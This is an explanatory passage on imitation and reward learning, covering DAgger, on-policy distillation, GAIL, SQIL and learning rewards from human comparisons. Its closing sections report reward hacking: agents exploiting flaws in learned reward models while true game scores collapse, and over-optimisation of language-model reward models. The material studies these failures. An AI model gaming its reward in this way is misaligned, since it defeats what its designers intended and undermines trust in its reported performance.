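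The algorithm keeps the old data because a policy trained only on the latest labels could get worse at handling the states that earlier versions reached. In the first few rounds, a poor policy can waste the teacher's time on states that a better one would never visit, so the algorithm can let the teacher choose some of the actions, with a probability that shrinks each round. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, which gives the learner full control from the second round on, often worked best. They tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human teacher and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the teacher, and it outperformed earlier methods on both.

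### The price of one wrong action

DAgger helps most when the teacher can recover from the learner's mistakes. The recoverability parameter, $\mu$, is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards:

$$\mu = \max_{h,\,s,\,a}\; \Big( Q_h^{\pi^*}(s, \pi^*(s)) - Q_h^{\pi^*}(s, a) \Big)$$

Here $Q_h^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ and letting the teacher, $\pi^*$, act from then on. For the car that drifts off-centre, $\mu$ is 5 if the teacher can bring it back in five steps and each step in the lane gives a reward of 1. If one wrong turn at the start of a 100-step episode can put the car in a ditch, $\mu$ is about 100.

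To see how $\mu$ limits the damage, imagine that the learner drives for the first $t$ steps and the teacher drives for the rest. Compare this with handing over one step earlier. Only the choice of action at step $t$ differs, so the later handover costs at most $\mu$ if the learner disagrees with the teacher there, and nothing if they agree. Moving the handover from the start of the episode to the end, one step at a time, turns the teacher's performance into the learner's. The learner's total shortfall is therefore at most

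$$\mu\,\varepsilon H$$

where $\varepsilon$ is its error rate in the states it reaches itself. If one early mistake can cost the whole episode, $\mu$ is about $H$, and the bound is no better than the worst case for cloning.

A low $\varepsilon$ is also harder to achieve here than in cloning, because the policy has to predict the teacher's actions both on the teacher's own path and in the odd positions that earlier versions of the policy reached. If the network is too simple to do both, $\varepsilon$ stays high and the bound guarantees little.

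When the set of candidate policies $\Pi$ includes the teacher's, a suitable version of DAgger can also bound the shortfall by the number of labelled episodes, $n$. As Foster and colleagues write it, the bound is of order

$$\frac{\mu H \ln|\Pi|}{n}$$

### What interaction saves

When cloning uses log loss and one policy for all the steps, and each step is worth up to 1, its guarantee has only a single factor of $H$. DAgger's has $\mu H$, so it is better only if $\mu$ is below 1, meaning that even the worst action loses less than one step's full reward. DAgger's improvement used to look large because the older analysis of cloning had $H^2$.

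Foster and colleagues also proved that no interactive method can do better in general. For any horizon $H$ and number of episodes $n$, they construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies on which every algorithm falls short of the teacher by at least a constant times $H/n$, even though $\mu$ is only 1.

A similar example shows why. Suppose one episode in 1,000 starts with the socket upside down, and the arm must then do the opposite of what it usually does at every step. Each wrong action loses one step's reward. After 1,000 episodes there is still a 37% chance that an upside-down socket has never come up, and a policy trained without one may get all $H$ steps wrong. A teacher who watches every episode can't prevent this, because she can only label the states that occur.

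Foster and colleagues still expect interaction to help in practice, for reasons that depend on the task and the kind of policy. If the designer trains a separate policy for each step, which almost nobody does, interaction replaces one factor of $H$ in the guarantee with $\mu$. For a 100-step task where no mistake reduces the total reward by more than 5, that is a 20-fold improvement.

Correcting the learner also helps when the teacher's behaviour is complicated but her corrections are simple. A teacher might grip a peg in many ways, for reasons that are hard for a network to learn, even though the same small adjustment would fix any grip. A clone has to learn how she chooses her grip, whereas a learner she corrects can grip the peg badly and learn only the adjustment. In a two-step task built on this idea, cloning needs more episodes as the first choice becomes more complex, while DAgger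 needs only a few however complex it is.

A learner can also seek out informative states. In another of their constructions, one state reveals which policy the teacher is following. The teacher never visits that state, so demonstrations don't include it and DAgger doesn't seek it out, but a learner that goes there on purpose and asks the teacher what to do can identify the policy almost at once. The researchers call both examples somewhat contrived. They also leave open how much interaction helps when none of the available policies matches the teacher's, which is probably the usual case with a human teacher.

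These results count labelled episodes. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead, and interaction then has an advantage under much broader conditions. Their algorithm runs the current policy, asks the teacher about one randomly chosen state, and updates the policy before asking again. Each label is therefore for a state the latest policy visited, whereas labelling a whole episode uses $H$ labels on a single version of the policy. After $N$ labels, the shortfall is at most of order $\mu H \ln|\Pi| / N$.

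To compare this with cloning, let $C$ be the cost of one interactive label, measured in recorded demonstration steps. The effort of $N$ labels would then pay for $CN/H$ demonstrations, and cloning's shortfall would be of order

$$\frac{R H \ln|\Pi|}{C N}$$

where $R$ is the highest possible return of an episode. Interaction has the better guarantee when $C$ is well below $R/\mu$. For a 100-step drive where no mistake costs more than 5, the break-even point is a label that costs as much as about 20 recorded steps.

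Li and Zhang tested this on four simulated robots with 1,000-step episodes, using trained networks as teachers. The interactive method matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks. But reaching a random state in an episode takes about 500 environment steps on average, so the method saves labels by using a lot more robot time, which hardly matters in a simulator.

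A combined method first rules out every policy that contradicts a set of recorded demonstrations, then collects labels from the teacher. Its guarantee is not much worse than the guarantee for using either demonstrations or labels alone, and in some experiments it did better than both.

### Taking over instead of labelling

A network can label a state with very little compute, but labeling is usually harder for a person. Someone steering a car turns the wheel, watches the car respond, and adjusts. When the learner is driving, the person's steering has no effect on the car, so she can't see when she has turned too far or too late, and her labels can be worse than her driving.

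The teacher could label a recording afterwards, without time pressure, but this is slow. At three seconds per label, the 50 steps of a five-second peg insertion take two and a half minutes. Each label takes as long as recording 30 steps, which is already too long to be worthwhile in the driving example above. DAgger also needs her to label again in every round, because each new policy reaches new states.

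Li and Zhang point out that recording a short stretch of corrective control may take less effort than labelling each of its states separately. Many robotics researchers therefore let the policy run while a person watches. She takes over when it is about to fail, brings the robot back to a good position, and returns control. The software adds the steps she controlled to the training data. She provides labels by controlling the robot as she normally would, and she doesn't have to demonstrate the parts that the policy already does well.

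*Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes two ways for an operator to correct a two-armed robot with dexterous hands. In a full takeover, the operator's commands dominate, which suits large recoveries. In shared control, the policy keeps running and the operator's input adds small corrections to its commands. Both methods record the command the robot carried out, and the corrected segments are used to fine-tune the policy.

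If the operator takes over late, the data include examples of getting out of trouble but not of avoiding it. The handover can also go wrong, because the operator's hand is rarely in the same pose as the robot's. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, cites evidence that this mismatch can make the robot's hand jump and that performance can get worse after the intervention. It therefore treats takeovers as data of mixed quality.

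*Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns images and an instruction into robot movements. People physically corrected the robot, and the software also turned corrections into short language commands for the policy to learn from. The policy reached 100% success on three tasks within 101 minutes of training on a real robot. On longer tasks, the success rate was 50% over 12 operations in a row. If half of the runs completed all 12, each operation succeeded about 94% of the time.

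The result shows that a robot can improve quickly when a person is there to correct it. But Jin and colleagues combined the corrections with reinforcement learning, so the robot also learned from its own successes and failures, and it is unclear how much of the improvement came from imitating the person.

### A teacher that scores every token

Using a neural network as the teacher removes most of the work for people. The network can provide an action in any state at any time, even while the learner is in control. Language-model developers use such teachers in on-policy distillation, in which a smaller student model writes an answer and a stronger teacher model scores every token.

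Thinking Machines, which names DAgger as an inspiration for its version, starts by giving the student a question. The student writes an answer, and the software stores the probability the student gave to each token it chose. The teacher then calculates the probability that it would have written the same token at each point. This takes a single pass through the text, which requires much less computation than having the large teacher model write its own answer.

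The training signal is the difference between the two log probabilities. Its average over the student's own choices is the per-token reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student is from the teacher:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\log \pi_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1..t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1..t})\Big]$$

Here $x_{1..t}$ is the text so far and $x_{t+1}$ is the next token. If the student gives its token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 0.5%, the penalty is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. If the teacher gives the token twice the student's probability, the reward is about 0.7. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to every token.

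Finally, the software uses each token's reward as its credit in an ordinary reinforcement learning update, which makes the penalised tokens less likely. The credit excludes the rewards of later tokens (a discount factor of zero), because Thinking Machines found no benefit from including them. Training can therefore start before an answer is finished.

The divergence is called "reverse" because it averages over the student's tokens instead of the teacher's. If the teacher uses two good methods equally often, a student that always picks one of them receives a penalty of only about 0.7 when it chooses, but a student that writes something the teacher would almost never write receives a much larger one. Training therefore tends to make the student settle on one good method instead of spreading its probability over many.

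One example in the post is a trick question about how many ice cubes are in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice melts, but the student treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that started the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer got almost no penalty because it was predictable from the tokens before it.

#### How much cheaper?

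The best-known comparison comes from the developers of Qwen3, a family of open models. They took a small model that had already learned from answers written by a teacher, then improved it further in two different ways. Thinking Machines reproduces their results on AIME'24, a set of competition maths problems, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions:

| Measure | No further training | Reinforcement learning | On-policy distillation |
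|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | Not reported | 17,920 | 1,800 |
| AIME'24 | 55.0% | 67.6% | 74.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.6% | 61.3% | 63.3% |

Distillation took about a tenth of the computing time and did better on both tests, although its lead on the science questions was only two points.

Thinking Machines then tried to replicate this with its own software. It trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 400,000 maths questions with answers from another model, after which it scored 60% on AIME'24. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using some 77,000 questions with four attempts each, raised its score to 70%.

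The company extended the trend from its first stage to estimate that ordinary supervised training would need about two million questions to reach 70%. On-policy distillation needed about nine times less computation than that if the written answers already existed, and about 30 times less if the comparison included producing them. Nobody trained a model on two million questions, so both figures depend on the trend continuing.

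The first stage, training the student on the 400,000 answers, took more than twice as much computation as the whole on-policy stage. It can be hard to skip because the student only gets scores for tokens it writes, so if it never writes a useful step, the scores can't make that step more likely.

The largest omission from both comparisons is the cost of training the teacher, which must already do the task better than the student. A company that distils one large model into many small ones can spread that cost over all of them, but a company trying to build the best model in the world may have no better model to use as a teacher. The student also learns the teacher's mistakes, since a low divergence only means that the teacher would probably have written the same thing.

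### Is more feedback better?

If a score for every token works better than one score for the whole answer, more scores might always be better. Several experiments in 2026 tested this by leaving some tokens out of training.

*DIAL-OPD* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) used a teacher with 4 billion parameters and a student with 0.6 billion. The student still wrote complete answers, but only a random selection of the tokens counted towards each update. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, the student scored 38.4% when 80% of the tokens counted, compared with 30.2% when all the tokens did. Every share the researchers tried from 40% to 90% beat using all the tokens.

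This is puzzling, because an update from randomly selected tokens points, on average, in roughly the same direction as one from all the tokens. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a small student can't absorb so many noisy signals. That would explain why choosing good tokens helps, but it is less clear why dropping random ones does. With a student as large as the teacher, the effect nearly vanished. Training on a random 30% of tokens gave 72.6%, compared with 71.2% for all of them, a difference of seven problems. The paper's introduction says the advantage is gone at this size, but a later section cites the same result as evidence for it.

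The paper has a more convincing explanation for why some tokens do harm. A token's reward depends only on the ratio of the two models' probabilities. If the student gives a token 8% and the teacher gives it 80%, the reward is $\ln 10$. The reward is the same if the student gives it 0.01% and the teacher 0.1%, even though the token is then very unlikely under both models. When the researchers trained on the 10% of tokens with the largest rewards, about a fifth of those tokens had a probability of at most 1% under both models, and these made up half of the total reward. Replacing them with other tokens raised accuracy from 25.6% to 38.4%.

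The method therefore ranks tokens by a mixture of the ratio and the difference between the two probabilities. When it kept the top 40% of tokens, it beat standard on-policy distillation by up to 5.25 points on average over seven maths benchmarks.

How much the student learns from a token also depends on where the token falls in the answer. In *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), training on the first 30% of each answer worked about as well as training on all of it, while training on the last 30% taught the student almost nothing. To find out why, the researchers had the teacher finish answers the student had started. The more the student had already written, the less often the teacher reached the right answer, until it did little better than the student.

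DAgger's guarantee is useful when the teacher can recover from the learner's mistakes, but a language model teacher often can't when it has to continue a long, confused argument. Its scores for the later tokens then reflect what it would write from that point, with little chance of recovering. Giving less weight to tokens that come after a lot of disagreement between teacher and student mainly made training faster. With a 4-billion-parameter student, accuracy on AIME 2025 after ten steps was 49.3% with this weighting and 42.4% without it. By the end of training, the figures were 49.7% and 48.0%.

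*1% of Tokens Can Be Enough* (2026) matched or exceeded full distillation in several settings, on maths and medical questions, using only 0.1% to 1% of the tokens. This is possible because the standard method's updates are noisy at some positions. It estimates the right update at each position from the one token the student happened to write, when a different token would sometimes have led to a very different update. The paper's method picks tokens by combining an estimate of how reliable each position is with existing measures of how useful it is.

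Selecting tokens doesn't necessarily reduce the compute needed for training, because most of these methods need the teacher's scores before they can decide which tokens to keep. Training only on the beginning of an answer is an exception, since the student can stop writing early. The results also don't suggest that one score per answer would be enough, because one percent of a 5,000-token answer is still 50 scores, each attached to a particular choice.

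### A model as its own teacher

A designer without a stronger teacher can sometimes make one by giving the same model more information. In self-distillation, one copy of the model, the student, answers the question. Another copy, the teacher, is given the question along with something the student didn't have, such as the correct solution or an error message, and uses it to score the student's tokens. This depends on solutions being easier to understand than to find.

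Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, give the teacher copy a reference solution. For example, the student has to find the derivative of $3x^2 + 2x - 5$ at $x = 2$. The teacher's prompt adds a worked solution ending in 14, followed by an instruction to understand it and solve the problem its own way. The teacher generates no text. Instead, the software feeds it the student's answer, compares the two copies' probabilities for every possible next token, and trains only the student to close the gap.

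The researchers found that the largest gaps were often in style and outweighed those in the mathematics, so they capped how much any one token could contribute. On maths benchmarks with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the method outperformed GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that compares attempts within a group, after the same number of training steps. It used answers of at most 1,024 tokens, compared with up to 16,000 for GRPO. GRPO did worse partly because it stalled. Within 100 steps, more than half of its batches contained no differences in score to learn from. Questions better matched to the model's ability might have reduced the method's lead.

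Hübotter and colleagues also tested their method, which learns from error messages, on tasks that return only a score. On these tasks, the method uses a successful attempt at a question as the extra information for judging the failed ones. It averaged 70.2% across science questions and tool use, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. Results varied a lot between subjects. On chemistry, one model trained this way reached 80.0% after five hours, compared with 57.5% for the better of two GRPO versions, but on biology GRPO scored higher for both models tested.

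The method can learn from error messages even before any attempt has succeeded. On very hard programming questions, it found solutions with about a third as many attempts as sampling answers repeatedly.

The teacher copy improves along with the student, so it doesn't impose the fixed limit that an outside teacher does. But the two can drift together, and Hübotter and colleagues made training more stable by having the teacher change more slowly than the student. The method also needs a model that can use the extra information well. The method's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, which suggests that small models don't teach themselves well.

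A teacher model that has read the solution may favour a step that makes sense only to someone who already knows how the argument ends. The student can copy that step on familiar problems but can't tell when to use it on a new one. A model trained to copy an operator has a similar problem when the operator reacts to things the model's camera doesn't show.

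## Learning the reward from people

A teacher who corrects a learner needs to know the right action in every state the learner reaches. If she doesn't, software can infer a reward from people's demonstrations, or fit one to their judgements of the learner's behaviour, without anyone writing a formula. The learner then uses trial and error to maximise that reward.

### Working backwards from behaviour

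Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual problem of finding a policy that does well on a given reward. It starts with demonstrations and looks for a reward under which the teacher's behaviour is the best available. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for this in 2000. The idea resembles inverse reward design, but the evidence is the teacher's behaviour rather than a reward formula she wrote.

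Learning a reward from demonstrations is difficult because many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since all policies score the same under it. Multiplying a reward by ten doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does adding a potential-based bonus. The demonstrations also contain no direct evidence about places the teacher never went.

In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng found a way to imitate a teacher without identifying the true reward. They described behaviour by a list of features, such as time spent in the right-hand lane and number of collisions, and assumed that the true reward was some weighted sum of them. If the learner's average features match the teacher's, the learner earns the same return as the teacher, whatever the weights are. If the averages differ, the returns differ by at most the distance between the averages times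 the length of the weight vector.

Feature matching only works if the features cover what the teacher cares about. Ho and Ermon tested a version of it on simulated robots in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). With only four demonstrations, it came close to the teacher's performance on Hopper, a one-legged robot. On Ant, which has four legs, it did worse than choosing actions at random.

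Maximum-entropy methods choose among rewards by making an assumption about how the teacher behaves. She takes better actions more often, but otherwise her choices are as random as the demonstrations allow. In each state, the probability that she takes action $a$ is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect after that action, plus a bonus for randomness in her later choices. The software then looks for the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable.

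Suppose an operator passes an obstacle on the left in nine of ten demonstrations. The best fit makes the left side worth $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, more than the right. If the reward were zero everywhere, the operator would be equally likely to choose either side, and the chance of going left at least nine times in ten would be only about 1%. The zero reward therefore fits badly, although it meets the original requirement that the teacher's behaviour be optimal.

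The demonstrations still don't show whether the reward includes a potential-based bonus. If the operator goes left all ten times, the best-fitting difference is infinite, so in practice the software also has to penalise extreme rewards.

The early algorithms also needed a lot of computation, because they solved a complete reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward.

### A contest between a policy and a classifier

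Ho and Ermon's method, usually known as GAIL, avoids this inner loop. They proved that if a reward is inferred without penalizing extreme values, a policy trained on it visits every state and takes every action exactly as often as the teacher. A designer who only wants the policy can therefore try to match these frequencies directly.

Matching them exactly would be a mistake when there are only a few demonstrations, because the learner would have to avoid every state that happened not to occur in them. GAIL instead trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's steps from the teacher's, and trains the policy to fool it. If $D(s,a)$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a step came from the learner, the contest is

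$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\log(1 - D(s,a))\big]$$

where $\pi_E$ is the teacher's policy. (The full version adds an optional bonus for randomness, which Ho and Ermon left out on all but one of their tasks.) Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Update the classifier on these steps and the teacher's.
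3. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, with $-\log D(s,a)$ as the reward.

A step earns a reward of about 0.1 if the classifier gives it a 10% chance of coming from the teacher, 0.7 at 50%, and 2.3 at 90%. The classifier keeps changing, so the reward does too. If the policy ever matches the teacher perfectly, the classifier can do no better than output 50% for every step.

GAIL handles compounding error because its classifier uses states as well as actions. A learner that drifts from the teacher's path receives less reward until it returns, and reinforcement learning accounts for these later losses.

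Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with cloning on simulated robots. Each demonstration contained about 50 recorded steps from a trained network. The table shows average returns (higher is better) and the number of environment steps GAIL used (cloning used none).

| Task | Demonstrations | Teacher | Cloning | GAIL | Environment steps for GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 4,516 | 25 million |
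| HalfCheetah | 25 | 4,463 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 25 million |
| Hopper | 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,614 | 25 million |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,571 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 25 million |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 75 million |
| Humanoid | 240 | 9,575 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 75 million |
| Reacher | 4 | −4.1 | −11.0 | −67.2 | 10 million |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.1 | −4.8 | −8.3 | 10 million |

On HalfCheetah, GAIL did better with four demonstrations than cloning did with 25. It used 21 fewer demonstrations, or about 1,050 fewer recorded steps, but it needed 25 million environment steps, roughly 24,000 for every recorded step saved. This may be worthwhile in a simulator, but a real arm taking ten steps a second would need 29 days to take that many.

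On Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target, cloning did better than GAIL, however. With four demonstrations, GAIL scored worse than random actions, while cloning was already fairly close to the teacher.

The exact figures deserve some caution because, for the larger robots, each appears to come from a single trained policy. On another walking robot, for example, cloning's return fell from 5,947 with 11 demonstrations to 1,264 with 18. More data shouldn't hurt performance that much, so random variation in training probably explains much of the drop. The gaps with very few demonstrations are more convincing because they are large and appear on several robots.

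Ho and Ermon also report that GAIL needed about as many environment steps as it had taken to train the teachers on the true reward. GAIL is therefore unlikely to save steps for a designer who has a dense reward she trusts. Ho and Ermon suggest starting from a cloned policy to speed up GAIL's training.

### One for the teacher, zero for the learner

Training a classifier and a policy against each other can be unstable, especially when the observations are images. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) replaces the classifier with a fixed reward of 1 for every step in the demonstrations and 0 for every step the learner takes. An off-policy algorithm learns action values from both kinds of step, with half of each training batch coming from the demonstrations.

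The learner's own steps get a reward of 0 even when they match the teacher's exactly. But the action values depend only on the state and the action, not on who acted, so a step that looks like the teacher's effectively gets an average of the two rewards. As the learner improves, it adds more of these steps to the pool with a reward of 0, but demonstrations always make up half of each batch, which keeps the average from falling below about 0.5. Steps unlike any demonstration stay at 0.

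The values then spread to states outside the demonstrations, which gives the learner a reason to return to the teacher's path even though no demonstration shows it how. If we ignore the bonus for randomness and use a discount factor of 0.99, a state where the learner needs ten steps to rejoin the path is worth about 90% as much as a state on it, and a state from which it never returns is worth nothing.

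In a car-racing game played from images, Reddy and colleagues started the car sideways, which never happened in the demonstrations. From this position, the teacher scored 480, SQIL 375 and GAIL −97. The clone scored −45 because it tended to drive straight into the grass. From the ordinary start, SQIL scored 704 and the clone 698, so the extra practice made almost no difference there. GAIL failed from both positions, which supports the complaint about training a classifier on images.

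The comparison from the sideways start somewhat favours SQIL, because it practised from that position and the clone couldn't, but this practice is what the method adds. SQIL had to practise in the situations its own policy led to. In a lunar landing game with an unfamiliar start, it succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 47% when the extra steps came from random actions and 12% without any steps of its own.

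Neither GAIL nor SQIL is likely to give the designer a reward that she can reuse. GAIL's classifier is trained against the current policy and changes with it, and SQIL's two reward values don't capture why the teacher acted as she did. Both methods also aim to match the teacher, so if she is mediocre, the result will be too. If a person can recognise better behaviour than she can produce, it makes sense to ask for her judgement.

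### Rating the learner as it acts

The most direct way to learn a reward from a person is to have them rate the learner as it acts. In TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, a trainer watches the learner and gives positive or negative signals for its recent actions. A model learns to predict these ratings from the state and the action. Because people take a moment to react, the software spreads each rating over the last few steps.

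The learner then takes the action that the model predicts the trainer will rate highest, without planning further ahead. This suits human ratings, which tend to reflect where people expect a step to lead. For example, a trainer usually praises a move towards the door because she expects the learner to go through it.

If the software added up the trainer's ratings like an ordinary reward, the learner could shuffle back and forth to collect praise, just as it could with a reward of 1 for every step closer to a goal. When only the next rating counts, the learner walks to the goal, but the trainer has to do all the planning. If a task requires a detour that looks unpleasant, she must know this and praise the detour as it happens.

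A TAMER trainer also has to keep watching the agent. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that TAMER's tasks were simple enough to learn fairly quickly. They trained Atari players for 50 million steps per game, which would have taken 926 hours to watch at 15 steps a second. They therefore had people judge a small sample of the behaviour and trained a reward model on those judgements to score the rest.

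### Which clip is better?

People found it easier to compare two clips consistently than to give each a score. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds and threw out the pairs that people couldn't compare.

The reward model gives every step a number, and the software adds these up over each clip. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the two totals into a probability that the person prefers clip $A$ to clip $B$:

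$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_{t} \hat r(s_t^A, a_t^A)\big)}{\exp\big(\sum_{t} \hat r(s_t^A, a_t^A)\big) + \exp\big(\sum_{t} \hat r(s_t^B, a_t^B)\big)}$$

Suppose the peg reaches the opening of the socket in clip $A$, which totals 3, and hovers beside it in clip $B$, which totals 1. The model then predicts that the person will choose $A$ with probability

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + e^1} = \frac{20.1}{20.1 + 2.7} \approx 0.88$$

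If she does choose $A$, the log loss is 0.13 and the model changes little. If she chooses $B$, the loss is 2.1, and training moves the two totals closer together. The loss depends only on the difference between the totals, just as a 200-point lead in chess ratings gives the same expected score for beginners and masters. Adding 5 to both totals doesn't change the loss, so the zero point of the learned reward is arbitrary.

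In this formula, a person makes mistakes mainly when two clips are nearly equal, but real people also press the wrong key on easy pairs. If one clip scores 10 points higher and the person picks the other by accident, the loss is 10, and this slip can distort the model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random, which reduces that loss to 3. This adjustment does not correct for consistent bias. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for these methods, uses the same formula and warns that ignoring the particular ways a teacher is irrational could lead to poor inferences.

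Training runs three processes at the same time. The policy acts and learns to score higher on the current learned reward, the software picks pairs of recent clips for people to compare, and the reward model updates on all the recent answers. To choose pairs, the software trains three reward models and picks the pairs on which their predictions differ most. On some tasks, this method did worse than choosing pairs at random.

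Clips also worked better than single frames. Longer clips gave more information per comparison than short ones, but less per frame. People needed some time to understand what was happening, so very short clips wasted their effort.

### A backflip that nobody can demonstrate

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the learner. On eight simulated robot tasks, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward after 700 comparisons by people. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons and 50 million steps per game, the method improved substantially on most of them, but in Q\*bert it never got past the first level. The researchers suspect that short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

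People answered in three to five seconds on average, so each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. They saw less than 1% of the learner's behaviour. The researchers estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

Their most striking example is a backflip by Hopper, a robot that is little more than a single jointed leg. No operator could easily steer it through a backflip, and it's unclear what formula would reward one, but a person can tell which of two clips looks more like a backflip. After 900 such comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

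Judging can therefore replace demonstrating when the body is unlike a human one, when the task is too fast or awkward for the controls, or when the designer wants better performance than any available teacher can demonstrate. But the person must be able to see what matters. The original robot tasks penalised strong joint torques, and the researchers removed this penalty because torques aren't visible in a video. People would have the same problem judging a robot that presses too hard when it scratches a patient's arm. They also need some familiarity with the task, so the Atari workers were told to play each game for five minutes before judging it.

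### What demonstrations added

Comparisons help only if the learner does something worth comparing. In a game where it must find a key, a learner that never gets near the key will wander about in both clips, and the person can only rate them equal. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tried to solve this in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* by starting from demonstrations.

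The experiments covered nine games, with three to nine recorded episodes of each, all played by a professional game tester. A policy first learned to imitate these episodes, then played the games itself, and clips of its play were compared to learn a reward. After that, reinforcement learning on the learned reward alternated with collecting new comparisons for 50 million steps. The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons and the shortest about 1,100. In most experiments, a program that could read the game's true score made the comparisons, which made many more runs practical.

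In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that require long exploration, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. Adding demonstrations made both games learnable. In Q\*bert, demonstrations plus about 1,100 comparisons did better than 6,800 comparisons without demonstrations. A single demonstrated episode was typically enough for a clear improvement, and overall the demonstrations roughly halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

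With only about 1,000 comparisons, the method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. It also outplayed the demonstrator in Pong and the racing game Enduro, though the demonstrator was no expert at Pong and lost by eight points on average. In Enduro the demonstrations held the learner back, because the algorithm kept pulling it towards the demonstrator's mediocre driving while the comparisons favoured better driving.

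People's comparisons were mostly about as useful as the program's, but worse in three games. In Montezuma's Revenge, people marked down clips in which the character died, which the game itself doesn't penalise, and the learner became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than scoring, so the learner sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. They also preferred clips in which the learner seemed to be exploring in a good direction, presumably to encourage it, but the learned reward trapped it in repetitive behaviour around those spots. Designers make the same mistakes when they write shaped rewards, and choosing between clips doesn't prevent them.

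### Twenty minutes of each

Ibarz and colleagues assumed 750 comparisons an hour, so the full schedule of 6,800 comparisons takes about nine hours. The five demonstrations of Montezuma's Revenge contain 17,949 steps, or 20 minutes of play.

In 20 minutes, a person can make 250 comparisons, each of which provides at most 1 bit of information. Playing for the same time produces nearly 18,000 actions, each chosen from 18 possibilities, which provide at most about 75,000 bits. The real figure is far lower because most actions repeat the previous one, and many of the bits only record the player's habits. Even so, demonstrations are a much faster way to show an untrained agent what to do, and they added less than 4% to the human time in the full schedule.

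The 250 comparisons concern the learner's own behaviour, including its mistakes, so they cover states the demonstrator never visited. They can also rank two attempts that are both better than the demonstrator's. But a comparison doesn't record how much better one clip is than the other. A reward of 10 against 11 produces the same answer as 10 against 100, and the model can learn the size of the gap only from other pairs that happen to link the two clips. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the learned reward failed to capture how much more rescuing a full load of divers is worth than shooting enemies.

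Demonstrations also require people who can play the game, whereas the people who compared clips were contractors with no background in reinforcement learning. If a skilled operator's time costs ten times as much as a contractor's, demonstrations lose part of their advantage. For most games in these experiments, a sensible plan was to record one or a few good episodes and spend the remaining human time on comparisons.

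### When more training makes things worse

A reward model is most reliable on clips like the ones people have judged. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever the model scores highest, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake. Beyond some point, the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and it is the form reward hacking takes when the reward is learned.

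Ibarz and colleagues deliberately caused learners to exploit flaws in a learned reward. They took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new learners on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed. This was much less of a problem in the original runs because people kept comparing new clips of the learner's behavior. Once it started to exploit a loophole, they could see this in the clips and mark them down. Christiano and colleagues saw something similar in Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the learner sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies.

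For language models, people compare two written answers instead of two clips. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured over-optimisation for such models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed far more judgements than people could supply, so they replaced human judges with a fixed "gold-standard" reward model and trained a second model, the proxy, on its judgements. They then measured how the gold score changed as they optimised the proxy's score, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one.

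For reinforcement learning, their formula for the gain in gold score is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the one it started from. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the proxy and on how much data it had. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The gain returns to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is $e$ times as far, whatever the constants are. So under this formula, a policy that goes about 2.7 times too far from its starting point loses everything it had gained.

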